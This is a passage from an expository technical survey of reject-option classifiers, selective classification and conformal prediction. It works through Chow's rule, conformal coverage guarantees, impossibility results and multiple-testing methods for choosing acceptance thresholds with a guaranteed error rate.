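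Each possible photograph has its own unknown probability of showing a cat, and a finite sample contains at most one label for nearly all photographs. Chow conceded in 1957 that realistic noise statistics are usually hard to estimate, even for printed digits. The common workaround, according to *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021), is to estimate the probabilities from examples and use the estimates in the formula as if they were the true values.

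Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, showed that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated class probabilities are wrong. If a model's estimates are too high for one class and accurate for the others, a single threshold accepts too many doubtful cases from that class. They proposed a separate threshold for each class and reported better results on remote-sensing images.

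Wrong probabilities also give a wrong estimate of the error rate. With the true probabilities, an operator could calculate the error rate without any labels by adding up the chance of error in every accepted case. Chow recommended a version that uses only the share of cases declined at each threshold, because a machine can count refusals but finding errors takes human inspection. For Gogulapati's overconfident classifier, the same calculation would have predicted only a quarter as many errors as actually occurred. In 1972, Keinosuke Fukunaga and David Kessell had already reported that the error rates they calculated from refusals were too low when they had to estimate the parameters of normal distributions from data.

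The cost d is often just as hard to find. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of an autopilot that can hand control back to the driver. Someone would have to assign numbers to how bad an unnecessary handover is and how bad a driving error is, and the car's behaviour would depend on their ratio.

Recent work has eased both requirements without removing them. Casacuberta and Kanade (2025), in *Selective Omniprediction and Fair Abstention*, train one predictor that users can later adapt to any of a broad family of costs for declining. It needs only estimates that are right on average within each of many overlapping groups, not the true probabilities. Its total cost is then close to that of the best model in a chosen comparison class, though that model may be poor. The user must still name a cost before the system can decide what to decline.

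### Fixing the error limit instead

An operator who cannot name a cost may still know what error rate is tolerable. In 2005 Tadeusz Pietraszek proposed fixing a limit on selective error and accepting as many cases as possible within it. Suppose the limit is 5% in the example above. An operator who set d to 0.05 would accept the 700 cases at 0.95 or above, with a selective error of 2.1%. But the limit applies to the average over all accepted cases, so the operator can add the 150 cases at 0.90 and a random half of the 100 cases at 0.70. That makes 900 accepted cases with 45 errors, or exactly 5%.

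The system still accepts cases in the same order as under Chow's rule but stops at a different point. Here it stops among the cases at 0.70, where Chow's rule would stop if d were 0.3. Anyone who knew the true probabilities could therefore translate an error limit into a cost. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* notes that nobody had formally established the best strategy for a fixed error limit in the general case, and derives it.

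Pietraszek also proposed the reverse problem, in which the operator fixes the acceptance rate and minimises error. This suits a bank whose clerks can check only 150 cheques in every 1,000. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) credits Chow with solving this version in 1957, again assuming the probabilities are known.

### Accepting only where every hypothesis agrees

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, asked what guarantees are possible from a finite training sample when both the probabilities and the distribution of the cases are unknown. They made a different strong assumption, that the labels contain no noise. A fixed rule determines the correct label of every case, and that rule belongs to a known set of candidates, called hypotheses.

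Suppose that a type of seal always fails at or above some cut-off temperature, which is a whole number of degrees from 1 to 100. Each possible cut-off is a hypothesis, so there are 100 hypotheses. In the training data, the hottest seal that survived was at 70 degrees and the coolest that failed was at 74, so the cut-off must be 71, 72, 73 or 74. All four remaining hypotheses predict survival below 71 degrees and failure at 74 or above, so the system accepts those predictions. The hypotheses disagree from 71 degrees to just below 74, so the system declines to answer in that range.

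The selective error of this rule is zero. The true hypothesis fits the training data, so it is always among the hypotheses that remain, and any label they all agree on is correct. This holds for every training sample. No system can accept more cases and still rule out errors completely. If it accepted a case on which two remaining hypotheses disagreed, either could be the true one, so its answer could be wrong.

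The acceptance rate does depend on luck in the training sample. With m independent training cases and N hypotheses, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that, with probability at least 1 − delta,

acceptance rate ≥ 1 − (N ln 2 + ln(1/delta)) / m

For 100 hypotheses, 1,000 training cases and a delta of 5%, the system accepts at least 92.8% of cases. With 1,000 hypotheses the guaranteed minimum falls to 30.4%, and with 1,500 there is no guarantee.

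The proof resembles the calculation for error-free samples in the exact binomial method:

1. Suppose some group of hypotheses agrees on at most a share 1 − ε of all cases.
2. The whole group can fit the training data only if every training case falls where its members agree. Any other case would rule out at least one of them.
3. The probability of this is at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most exp(−εm).
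4. There are at most 2^N groups, so the probability that any such group survives is at most 2^N × exp(−εm). Setting this equal to delta and solving for ε gives the bound.

For the seals, the bound is looser than necessary. The cut-offs that remain always form a consecutive run, so there are only 5,050 possible groups instead of 2^100. Applying the same argument to 5,050 groups guarantees an acceptance rate of 98.8%. But the general bound cannot be improved by more than a constant factor. To show this, El-Yaniv and Wiener construct a set of hypotheses that each label one input positive and all the others negative. A negative training case then rules out only one hypothesis, so narrowing them down takes many cases.

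Avoiding every error can mean declining more cases than a system that always answers would get wrong. By a standard result, a system that picked any remaining cut-off and answered every case would have an error rate of at most 0.76% with the same 1,000 training cases and the same delta. That bound grows with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses, whereas the bound on declined cases grows with the number itself.

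### When the acceptance rate falls to nothing

Most useful models have infinitely many possible settings. Even a linear classifier, which separates two classes with a straight line, can place the line in infinitely many ways. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that no positive acceptance rate can be guaranteed for linear classifiers under every distribution.

In their counterexample, the points of each class lie along an arc, and the two arcs bulge towards each other. A new point on one arc always lies slightly beyond the straight line joining its neighbours in the training data, on the side facing the other class. Some line therefore classifies all the training points correctly but the new point wrongly, while another line classifies them all correctly. Because the two lines disagree in this way at every new point, the system declines everything, however large the training sample.

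Other distributions are less hostile. What matters is how many training cases are needed to determine which hypotheses remain. For the seals it is only two, the hottest survivor and the coolest failure. If the number is small compared with the whole sample, El-Yaniv and Wiener can guarantee a high acceptance rate even for infinitely many hypotheses. They show that this eventually happens for linear classifiers when the data come from a fixed number of normal distributions. With k features per case and a fixed delta, the declined share is at most a constant times

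(log m)^(k²) / m

This goes to zero as m grows, which the paper presents as a strong sign that the method could be useful in practice. But for ten features, using natural logarithms and ignoring the constant, (log m)^100 exceeds m until m has about 280 digits. The true acceptance rate may be much higher, but the formula gives no useful guarantee at realistic sample sizes.

The rule is practical to run for linear classifiers. The system adds the new case to the training data with a positive label and checks whether a straight line can still separate the classes, then repeats the check with a negative label. If a line can separate them in both cases, the system declines to answer.

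### What was still missing in 2010

A single wrong training label can break the zero-error guarantee. Suppose the true cut-off for the seals is 72 degrees, but someone records the survivor at 70 as a failure, and the next hottest survivor was at 66. The remaining cut-offs are 67 to 70. All of them predict failure from 70 degrees upwards, so the system accepts wrong predictions between 70 and 72. With more wrong labels, there may be no hypothesis that fits the data.

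Some guarantees existed for noisy labels. Yoav Freund, Yishay Mansour and Robert Schapire published one in 2004 for a weighted vote among hypotheses. As El-Yaniv and Wiener report it, given enough data, the vote's error rate is at most about twice that of the best single hypothesis, and the share of cases declined is at most about five times the best hypothesis's error rate. If the best hypothesis is wrong 4% of the time, these limits are 8% and 20%. An operator who needs an error rate of at most 5% cannot set that limit. *Agnostic Selective Classification* (Wiener and El-Yaniv, 2011) extended the agreement idea to noisy labels by aiming to match the best hypothesis in the set instead of avoiding all errors. The exact method requires finding the hypothesis with the fewest training errors, which is computationally hard, so in practice they approximated it. Matching the best hypothesis also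 doesn't meet the operator's limit if that hypothesis is wrong too often.

Engineers had meanwhile built ways of declining to answer into many kinds of model, including neural networks, but El-Yaniv and Wiener found that most of their papers offered no guarantee on the error rate. Operators could already use the exact binomial limit to check one threshold fixed in advance, for any model and with noisy labels. They still needed a general procedure that could take any trained model and a chosen error limit and search for a threshold that accepted as many cases as possible while keeping the guarantee valid. Geifman and El-Yaniv published one for neural networks in 2017.

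## Prediction sets and why their guarantee does not reach the individual case, 1998 to 2021

A system that is unsure of a case can return a prediction set instead of declining to answer. Conformal prediction, which dates from 1998, produces such sets with guaranteed coverage, but the guarantee does not make it safe to accept an answer just because it is the only one in its set.

### From tolerance regions to conformal prediction

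The idea behind conformal prediction goes back to the tolerance regions of Samuel Wilks in 1941. Suppose a factory tests 19 ropes and records the load at which each one breaks. The 19 loads divide the number line into 20 intervals, including those below the lowest load and above the highest. If the next rope is exchangeable with these and no two ropes break at the same load, its breaking load is equally likely to fall in any of the 20 intervals. The range from the lowest load to the highest covers 18 of them, so it contains the next load with probability 18/20, or 90%, whatever the distribution of loads.

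Abraham Wald and John Tukey extended the method to several measurements at once in the 1940s. *Conditional predictive inference for stable algorithms* (2018) describes a tolerance region in many dimensions as more ambitious than the user needs. For example, a user classifying a photograph already has the thousands of numbers that make up even a tiny image, and only wants to predict its label.

Conformal prediction uses a single number, called a conformal score, to measure how badly a possible answer fits a case. The label "truck" should get a high score on a photograph of a cat. Wilks's argument then applies to these scores. Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and Vladimir Vapnik began the original form of the method in 1998. In that form, the software adds the new photograph to the training data with the trial label "cat", retrains the model and checks whether the photograph's score is unusually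 high compared with the others. It repeats this for every label and returns the labels that pass.

Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026) explain in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* that each check tests whether the cases still look exchangeable when the new one has its trial label. Like Clopper and Pearson's interval, the set consists of the candidates that a test does not reject. Tibshirani and colleagues also give a short proof of the known result that any method with guaranteed coverage for all exchangeable data is a conformal method with some choice of score.

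Retraining a neural network ten times for every photograph is far too slow. In 2002 Harris Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced split conformal prediction, which trains the model only once and computes the scores on a separate calibration set, but the calibration cases cannot be used for training.

### The split algorithm and its proof

Here alpha is the highest allowed probability that the set misses the true answer. The algorithm has four steps:

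1. The operator trains the model on some of the labelled cases and keeps n others for calibration.
2. For each calibration case, the operator computes the conformal score of the true answer. With a classifier, a simple choice is one minus the softmax output for the correct label.
3. The threshold is the k-th smallest of these scores, where k is (n + 1)(1 − alpha), rounded up.
4. For a new case, the set contains every answer whose score is at or below the threshold.

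Suppose 20 calibration photographs have the following scores, in order:

0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.09, 0.11, 0.13, 0.16, 0.20, 0.24, 0.29, 0.35, 0.42, 0.51, 0.60, 0.72, 0.91

For 90% coverage, k is 21 × 0.9 = 18.9, rounded up to 19. The 19th score is 0.72, and the set for a new photograph contains every label with a softmax output of at least 0.28. If the outputs are 0.55 for cat, 0.33 for dog and 0.07 for deer, the set is {cat, dog}. If the output for automobile is 0.97, the set is {automobile}. If no label reaches 0.28, the set is empty.

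The proof that the coverage is at least 90% uses only the ranks of the scores:

1. The calibration cases played no part in training, so the model treats them and the new case alike. The 20 calibration scores and the score of the new photograph's true label are therefore 21 exchangeable numbers.
2. If there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 21.
3. The new score is at or below the 19th smallest calibration score exactly when its rank among all 21 is 19 or lower. The probability of this is 19/21, or 90.5%.
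4. For any n, the probability is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − alpha because of how k was rounded. Ties can only increase it.

Without the added 1, the operator would use the 18th score, and coverage would be 18/21, or 85.7%. For 99% coverage, k would be 21, but there are only 20 scores, so the threshold would be infinite and every set would contain all ten labels. The operator would need at least 99 calibration cases to get a finite threshold.

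Angelopoulos and Bates point out that if the scores were random noise, the sets would still reach 90% coverage, but only by including enough randomly chosen labels. A better score gives smaller sets. Tibshirani and colleagues show that the score giving the smallest sets on average is one divided by the true probability of the answer given the input. As with Chow's rule, nobody knows that probability. If the softmax outputs were the true probabilities, one minus the output would be ideal too, because it would rank answers in the same order.

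The algorithm also works when the predicted value is a number, such as the fall in a patient's blood pressure. The score can then be the distance between the predicted and the true value, and the set is the prediction plus or minus the threshold.

### Coverage with the calibration set in hand

The 90.5% in the example is an average over calibration sets. With the threshold fixed at 0.72, coverage is the share of photographs in the population whose true label scores 0.72 or less, which could be 80% or 97%.

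The distribution of this share has an exact formula if the scores never tie. Coverage is below some level c when at least k of the n calibration scores come from the lowest-scoring share c of the population. Each score does so with probability c, so

P(coverage < c) = P(Bin(n, c) ≥ k)

This is the Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k, which was already part of the theory of tolerance regions in the 1940s. Vovk derived the corresponding guarantee for split conformal prediction in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012). With 20 calibration photographs, coverage is below 90% for 39% of calibration sets and below 80% for 7%. For Kladny and colleagues' calibration sets of 10 colon-tissue images, the formula gives coverage below 85% for 19.7% of sets, close to the 19% they observed.

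With 1,000 calibration cases, coverage is typically between 88% and 92%, which is why Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about that many. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) proves that if scores can tie, the chance of coverage falling below any given level is no higher than the Beta distribution implies.

An operator can also ask for a guarantee about the calibration set in hand, such as coverage of at least 90% with a failure probability of 5%. The classical theory had a separate kind of tolerance region for this, and split conformal prediction provides the same guarantee with a larger k. With 1,000 cases, the operator uses about the 916th smallest score instead of the 901st. With 20 cases, even the largest score is not enough, because it gives coverage below 90% with probability 0.9^20, or 12%. The operator needs at least 29 cases, by the same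 calculation that gave 59 error-free cases for a 5% error limit.

### Accepting when the set holds one answer

Even with that stronger guarantee, coverage is an average over all new cases. An operator who acts on a prediction only when its set contains a single answer needs to know how often those sets are wrong. Suppose 1,000 new cases turn out as follows:

| Prediction set | Cases | True answer missing | Share missing |
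|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 500 | 90 | 18% |
| Several answers | 500 | 10 | 2% |
| All sets | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

Coverage is 90%, as guaranteed, but 18% of the accepted predictions are wrong. The guarantee limits the total number of misses, but not how many fall among the single-answer sets. A larger set has more chances to contain the true answer, so the misses can easily concentrate in the small ones.

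When there are only two possible answers, every error must come from a set that contains one answer or none, because a set with both answers cannot be wrong. If half the sets contain both answers, none are empty, and coverage is 90%, then 20% of the single-answer sets are wrong.

It cannot get worse than that at the same acceptance rate. If sets miss the true answer in at most a share alpha of all cases, then

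selective error ≤ alpha / acceptance rate

which is 10% / 50%, or 20%, here. An operator who wanted at most 5% errors while accepting half the cases would need sets with 97.5% coverage. But raising the coverage makes the sets larger, so fewer of them contain a single answer.

The rule does less harm when the model is good enough that nearly every set contains one label. Vovk tested 95% prediction sets on Spambase, which has 4,601 messages labelled as email or spam, using 999 calibration cases and 1,000 test cases. Averaged over eight random splits, 98.6% of the sets contained one label, and about 4.9% of those were wrong. But the sets left out the true label more often for spam (9.1%) than for legitimate emails (3.6%).

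Angelopoulos and Bates suggest measuring coverage separately for sets of different sizes on labelled cases. In the example above, this would reveal the 18%. But this is only a check, and conformal prediction does not guarantee good coverage for every set size.

### Why no method can guarantee coverage for every input

One response would be to require 90% coverage for each input separately, so that errors could not concentrate in the single-answer sets or anywhere else. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give the example of a doctor who gives each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. Ranges with 95% coverage on average could still be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as coverage for older patients was above 95%. Patients would rather have a range that is right 95% of the time for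 people exactly like them.

Vovk, and separately Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, proved that no useful distribution-free method can promise this. Tibshirani and colleagues give a short version of the proof, which here uses photographs with ten possible labels:

1. Take one particular photograph, x, that is so specific that the chance of drawing it again is zero.
2. Imagine a second population, identical to the real one except that x is equally likely to have any of the ten labels.
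3. No calibration set will contain x, so the data look the same whichever population they come from. The method must therefore produce the same sets for x, on average, in both.
4. In the second population, a set with at least 90% coverage at x must contain nine of the ten labels on average.
5. The set for x must therefore be just as large in the real population, even if x obviously shows a cat.

The method does no better than one that ignores the data and returns all ten labels 90% of the time and an empty set otherwise. For numerical answers with no upper or lower limit, the expected length of the set is infinite. Instead of changing the answer at one point, Vovk changes the answers across a region of inputs so small that the sample will probably miss it. Bahadur and Savage's proof about means also relies on what a finite sample can miss, but it uses a rare event with a large effect on the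 mean instead of a small region.

The result does not apply to inputs that recur. If a model uses only a patient's sex and blood group, the operator can calibrate on earlier patients with the same values. The result also does not apply if the operator assumes a form for the distribution. For example, the standard prediction interval for linear regression has the right coverage at every input if the relationship is linear and the errors are normal with constant variance.

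A weaker assumption is that similar inputs have similar distributions of answers. According to the review *Conformal Prediction* (2020), Lei and Wasserman proposed "local validity", which is stronger than average coverage but weaker than coverage at every input, and is achievable with a finite sample. Under mild smoothness conditions, it leads to correct coverage at each input as the sample grows, but it doesn't guarantee this at any particular sample size.

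### Why large groups are no easier

A doctor might settle for 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. An easy way to achieve this is to raise the overall coverage to 99.5%. The ranges then miss at most 0.5% of all patients, and even if all of those patients belong to one such group, they make up at most 5% of it. But ranges with 99.5% coverage are usually much wider than ranges with 95%.

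Barber and colleagues proved that no distribution-free method can do essentially better if the guarantee has to hold for every possible group of that size. The argument replaces the population with a very long list of patients drawn from it. A sample of a few hundred from the list will almost certainly contain no patient twice, so nobody could tell it from a sample of the original population. But each patient on the list has one fixed outcome, so the patients whom the ranges miss form a group that could be defined by features alone. If the ranges always miss the same 2% of patients, adding enough others to reach 10% gives a group with only 80% coverage.

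The lower limit on width also allows a method to return an empty range at random for some patients and use the remaining error allowance on the rest, but this is no more useful to a doctor.

### No shrinking interval for one person's probability

An operator deciding whether to accept a prediction might prefer to know the probability that this particular prediction is wrong. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, showed that a distribution-free confidence interval for such a probability cannot become narrow, even with unlimited data, except for inputs that recur. This holds even when the interval has to be right only on average over new cases, not for each one.

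The proof compares two populations. In the first, each patient has a 50% chance of responding to a drug. In the second, a coin tossed in advance for each patient has made that patient certain to respond or certain not to. As long as no patient appears twice, samples from the two populations look the same, with about half the patients responding and no pattern in who does.

In the second population, each patient's true probability is 0 or 1. A valid 90% interval must contain the correct value 90% of the time. Nothing in the data indicates which value is correct, so the interval has to contain both 0 and 1 at least 80% of the time. Since the method cannot distinguish the two populations, its intervals must be just as wide in the first, where every patient's true probability is 0.5.

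Barber also calculated the minimum average length of these intervals. When everyone's probability is 0.5, a 90% interval must have an average length of at least 0.9, however large the sample. For a model whose every prediction has a 5% chance of being wrong, the average length must be at least 0.25. With enough labels, Clopper and Pearson's method would estimate this model's overall error rate to any desired precision, but a distribution-free interval for the error probability of a single prediction would still typically have to run from about zero to 25%.

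Intervals can shrink if the operator assumes that the probability changes smoothly from one input to the next, since nearby cases then provide evidence about each other. If the assumption is wrong, the intervals may be wrong too.

### Guarantees for groups chosen in advance

The impossibility results rule out guarantees that hold for every input or for every large group. They still allow guarantees for a limited number of groups, if the operator chooses the groups before seeing the calibration data. Vovk motivates such guarantees with the example of a method whose error rate is 10% for men and 0% for women. If the two groups are equally common, the overall error rate is 5%, which understates the rate for men and overstates it for women.

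The simplest remedy is to compute a separate threshold for each group from that group's calibration cases. The rank argument then holds within each group. This method also works when the groups are defined by the true label, which is unknown for a new case, because the software can compare each candidate label with that label's threshold. On Spambase, using separate thresholds for email and spam changed the error rate from 3.6% to 5.1% for email and from 9.1% to 5.2% for spam. The share of sets containing both labels rose from 0.4% to 1.2%.

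The main drawback is that calibrating each group separately requires more data. If an operator divides 1,000 calibration cases equally among ten groups, coverage within a group will usually be between about 84% and 95%, instead of 88% to 92% for the whole population. For a group with fewer than nine cases, the only set that guarantees 90% coverage is one that contains every possible answer. Vovk advises against letting a typical group fall below about 100 cases.

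Groups may also overlap, since a patient can be a woman, over 65 and diabetic. Barber and colleagues compute a threshold for each of the patient's groups and use the highest, with a small correction. The guarantee then holds for each group above a chosen size, but the ranges are wider than they would be for most of the groups alone.

How much wider the prediction sets become depends on how flexible the collection of groups is. Barber and colleagues measure this flexibility by the collection's Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of points from which the groups can pick out every possible subset. If each group consists of all patients within some distance of a chosen point, the dimension is only one more than the number of features. If the groups can pick out almost any subset, the operator is again promising coverage for every large group. Even with a modest dimension, finding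 the highest threshold among infinitely many overlapping groups may take too long.

A more general approach replaces groups with functions. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) describes a condition that Gibbs and colleagues, among others, have used:

average of h(X) × (C − (1 − alpha)) = 0

Here X is the input, C is 1 if the set contains the true answer and 0 otherwise, and h is a function the operator chooses. If h is 1 for patients over 65 and 0 for everyone else, the condition means coverage for patients over 65 is exactly 1 − alpha. If h is 2 for photographs taken at night and 1 for those taken by day, the condition means coverage would be 1 − alpha if night photographs became twice as common relative to day ones.

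A guarantee for a whole family of such functions therefore covers a family of covariate shifts, and the operator doesn't need to know which one will happen. Weighted conformal prediction instead corrects for one particular shift. The family has to be limited, because requiring the condition for every possible h would amount to requiring correct coverage at almost every input, which is impossible. The condition offers no protection if the relationship between inputs and answers changes, because h only reweights the inputs.

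### Restoring coverage among selected cases

The cases that matter to an operator are often those the system selects, such as promising drugs or predictions that look safe enough to accept. Coverage can fall well below the nominal level in such a group. In *Selective Conformal Inference with FCR Control*, Bao, Huo and colleagues (2023) found that intervals with a nominal coverage of 90% contained the true price for only 61.51% of the selected houses in their data.

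A crude correction is to multiply alpha by the share of cases selected. If the system selects half the cases, the operator makes 95% intervals to get 90% coverage among those selected. The same arithmetic gives the limit on selective error for single-answer sets. The correction widens every interval, even when the selected cases are no harder than the rest.

Bao and colleagues instead apply the selection rule to the calibration set too, discard the cases it would not have selected, and compute the threshold from the rest. A selected new case is then exchangeable with the remaining calibration cases, so the rank argument gives at least 90% coverage among selected cases. Unlike a single input, the selected group is a sizeable share of the population, so the calibration set contains cases from it.

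The proof requires a selection rule that treats calibration cases and new cases alike, such as a cut-off fixed in advance or a quantile of the selection scores of all the cases together. Choosing the ten best new cases does not meet this requirement, because the cut-off then depends only on the new cases. Bao and colleagues need a separate argument for such rules.

Selection rules that change as cases arrive are even harder to handle. In *CAP*, Bao, Huo and colleagues (2025) choose a new set of comparable past cases each time the system selects a case. In one simulation with a target miss rate of 10%, ordinary conformal intervals missed the true value for 20.95% of the selected cases, while their method missed it for 7.62%. An older method that tightens alpha missed it for only 1.59%, but its intervals were excessively wide.

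These methods correct the coverage of the sets but do not make single answers safe to act on. Suppose the operator in the earlier example fixes the single-answer rule using separate data, then recalibrates on the calibration cases that pass it. Before recalibration, only about 82% of the accepted cases' sets contained the true answer, so the threshold must rise to bring coverage to 90%. At least 40 or so of the 500 accepted cases must then have a second answer in their sets. The operator gets reliable sets for the accepted cases but no longer has a single answer to act on in each. Conformal selection, a related method, does not change the answers and limits the expected share of errors among the cases it selects. To limit selective error with a stated failure probability, the operator has to bound that error directly.

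## Choosing an acceptance threshold with a guaranteed error rate, 2017 to 2026

The exact binomial limit holds for a single threshold chosen before the operator sees the calibration data. Operators rarely know in advance which threshold they want, so they invalidate the limit by trying many on the same calibration set and keeping the one that accepts the most cases while its limit stays within the target.

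Testing more thresholds makes it more likely that an unsafe rule will pass, just as checking the limit after every new case does. For example, three thresholds might accept 59, 93 and 124 cases. If the score is useless and every threshold has a true selective error just above 5%, each has less than a 5% chance of meeting a 5% target by luck, but the chance that at least one does is 9.3%. With hundreds of thresholds, that chance would be higher still.

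### Searching by halves

Geifman and El-Yaniv reduced the problem in 2017 by testing only a few thresholds. Their algorithm takes a trained network, a score, a target alpha, a failure probability delta and m labelled cases:

1. Sort the m cases by score.
2. Set the threshold at the middle case, count the accepted cases and the errors among them, and compute the exact binomial upper limit with a failure probability of delta/k, where k is log2(m), rounded up.
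3. If the limit is below alpha, try a looser threshold, halfway towards the loosest one still in play. If not, try a stricter one in the same way.
4. Stop after k steps, when the search has narrowed to a single case.

With 5,000 cases, k is 13. Each limit fails with probability at most delta/13, so the chance that any of the 13 fails is at most delta. Trying all 5,000 thresholds with the same correction would require using delta/5,000 for each.

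The binomial formula applies to a fixed number of cases, but the number of accepted cases is random. The proof therefore considers each possible number separately. If a threshold accepts 3,000 calibration cases, those cases are independent draws from the population it accepts, and the limit fails with probability at most delta/k. The same bound on the failure probability applies for every other number of accepted cases, so it also applies overall.

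The proof also treats the 13 thresholds as fixed, although each one after the first depends on earlier results. This does not matter if selective error only rises as the rule accepts more predictions, because the search can then pass an unsafe threshold for the first time only if every earlier result was correct. That leaves one possible sequence of at most 13 tests. If selective error can also fall, other sequences are possible, and the proof does not cover them all.

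An operator should also keep the last threshold that passed, because the published algorithm returns the last one tried, even if its limit was above the target.

The table shows Geifman and El-Yaniv's CIFAR-10 results at the 1% target and three looser ones, all with delta at 0.001. The last column is recalculated from their calibration counts.

| Target | Accepted (test) | Selective error (test) | Published limit | Exact limit for the same counts |
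|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78.6% | 0.92% | 0.99% | 1.5% |
| 2% | 84.7% | 1.49% | 1.99% | 2.5% |
| 3% | 89.7% | 2.61% | 2.98% | 3.6% |
| 5% | 96.0% | 4.86% | 4.91% | 5.8% |

The published limits are too low for the stated delta. At the 1% target, the rule accepted 78.22% of the calibration images and got 0.79% of those wrong, or about 31 errors in 3,911. A system with a true error rate of 0.99% does at least that well about 12% of the time, so the published limit of 0.99% can't be one that fails only once in a thousand. With delta/13, the exact limit is 1.5%, which is above the target, so the algorithm should have chosen a stricter threshold.

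The paper's best-known result has the same problem. It uses ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The stated guarantee is that, with 99.9% confidence, the right label will be among the network's top five guesses for at least 98% of accepted images, with almost 60% of images accepted. However, the calibration counts support a limit of about 2.3% on the error rate, not 2%. Selective error on the test images still stayed below the target in every experiment in the paper. The algorithm is sound apart from the gap in the proof, but an operator who computes the limits correctly should expect to accept fewer cases than the paper's tables suggest.

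### When one crossing point is enough

Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021) showed in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* how to search without dividing delta. Their method produces prediction sets and can give some misses a larger loss than others. In their example, a system lists possible diagnoses for a brain scan, and the loss is 100 for leaving out a stroke but 0.1 for leaving out "normal". The operator wants the smallest sets whose average loss is at most alpha, with a failure probability of delta.

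A single threshold controls the size of the sets. Loosening it adds labels and removes none, so the loss never rises. The operator computes an upper limit on the average loss at each threshold, using the full delta each time. The search starts with the largest sets, which contain every label and have no loss, and shrinks them as long as the limit stays below alpha.

Trying many thresholds requires no correction because the average loss only rises as the sets shrink, so it crosses alpha at one point. The search can end with unsafe sets only if it continues past that point, which requires the upper confidence limit there to be below alpha when the true average loss is exactly alpha. This happens with probability at most delta, however many thresholds the operator tries.

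Selective error can cross the target more than once as the threshold changes. For example, a network might give its highest scores to a small group of images that it often misclassifies, perhaps because they are unlike anything in its training data.

| Score group | Share of cases | Error rate in group | Selective error if the rule accepts this group and all above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 10% | 8% | 8.0% |
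| High | 40% | 1% | 2.4% |
| Middle | 30% | 4% | 3.0% |
| Low | 20% | 20% | 6.4% |

With a 5% target, the rules that accept 50% or 80% of cases are safe, while those that accept 10% or 100% are not. An operator who took any threshold that passed could therefore choose an unsafe one that is either too strict or too lenient. Selective error also has no equivalent of the set that contains every label, which always includes the correct one. The strictest threshold accepts the fewest calibration cases, so the limit on its error is the least precise, and in this example its true error is also the highest.

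### Learn then Test

Angelopoulos and colleagues removed the one-way requirement in *Learn then Test*, which they released in 2021 and published in 2025. For each threshold, they test the null hypothesis that selective error is above alpha. The p-value here is the same binomial probability used to check a single threshold, which is the chance of seeing so few errors among the accepted cases if the true rate were exactly alpha. A small p-value suggests that the threshold is safe. The operator then applies a standard multiple-testing procedure that keeps the chance of certifying any unsafe threshold at or below delta. Because the guarantee covers every certified threshold at once, the operator can choose any of them, even by looking at the calibration data again.

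The simplest such procedure is the Bonferroni correction. With N thresholds, it certifies those with a p-value of at most delta/N. Each unsafe threshold then has at most a delta/N chance of being certified, and these chances add up to at most delta.

Fixed-sequence testing runs every test at the full level delta. The operator orders the thresholds without looking at the calibration data, tests them in that order and stops at the first failure. The procedure can certify an unsafe threshold only if it certifies the first unsafe one in the order, which happens with probability at most delta.

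This argument works even if selective error rises and falls as the threshold changes. It also covers the search that Bates and colleagues use, which on a finite list of thresholds is a fixed-sequence test starting from the largest sets. This starting point suits their kind of loss because those sets are certain to be safe.

### Three thresholds worked through

Suppose alpha and delta are both 5%, and the operator has fixed in advance three thresholds that accept 300, 500 and 700 cases in the calibration set. Bonferroni certifies a threshold if its p-value is at most 0.05/3, or about 0.0167, while fixed-sequence testing allows up to 0.05.

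| Accepted | Errors | Observed error | p-value | Bonferroni | Fixed sequence, strictest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 6 | 2.0% | 0.0066 | certified | certified |
| 500 | 15 | 3.0% | 0.0199 | not certified | certified |
| 700 | 40 | 5.7% | 0.83 | not certified | fails, so testing stops |

Fixed-sequence testing lets the operator accept 500 cases, while Bonferroni allows only 300. Holm's method, a refinement of Bonferroni, also allows 500. It compares the smallest p-value with delta/3 and, if that passes, the next smallest with delta/2, which is 0.025.

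The difference grows with the number of thresholds. If the operator had listed 1,000 thresholds, both Bonferroni and Holm would require the smallest p-value to be at most 0.00005, and neither could certify even the threshold with 6 errors in 300. Fixed-sequence testing could still reach 500 if every stricter threshold on the list also passed.

That proviso makes the order matter. An operator who tested the same three thresholds from loosest to strictest would fail at 700 and certify nothing. In the example with four score groups, an operator who started from the strictest threshold would usually fail the first test, although two of the looser rules are safe. One remedy is to start at several points on the list and divide delta between them.

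### Choosing where to start

Angelopoulos and colleagues tried the method on ImageNet with 5,000 calibration images, 45,000 validation images, alpha at 15% and delta at 10%. They used the network's largest softmax output as the score. They considered 1,001 thresholds, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.001, and left out any that accepted fewer than 25 calibration images. They repeated the experiment on 100 random splits.

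A minimum of 25 accepted images is low for a fixed-sequence test that begins with the strictest threshold. With 25 images, the p-value is at most 0.10 only if there is no more than one error. Even if the true error rate among those images were 2%, far below the 15% target, there would be two or more errors about 9% of the time, and the search would end without certifying any threshold. Starting at a threshold that accepts a few hundred images makes this failure much rarer, but means that no stricter threshold can be certified.

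Operators can also use data to find a good testing order, as long as they run the tests on different data. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) does this for language models with several settings to adjust at once, such as how many input words to drop and how many layers to skip. Testing every combination would be slow, and the Bonferroni correction would require tiny p-values.

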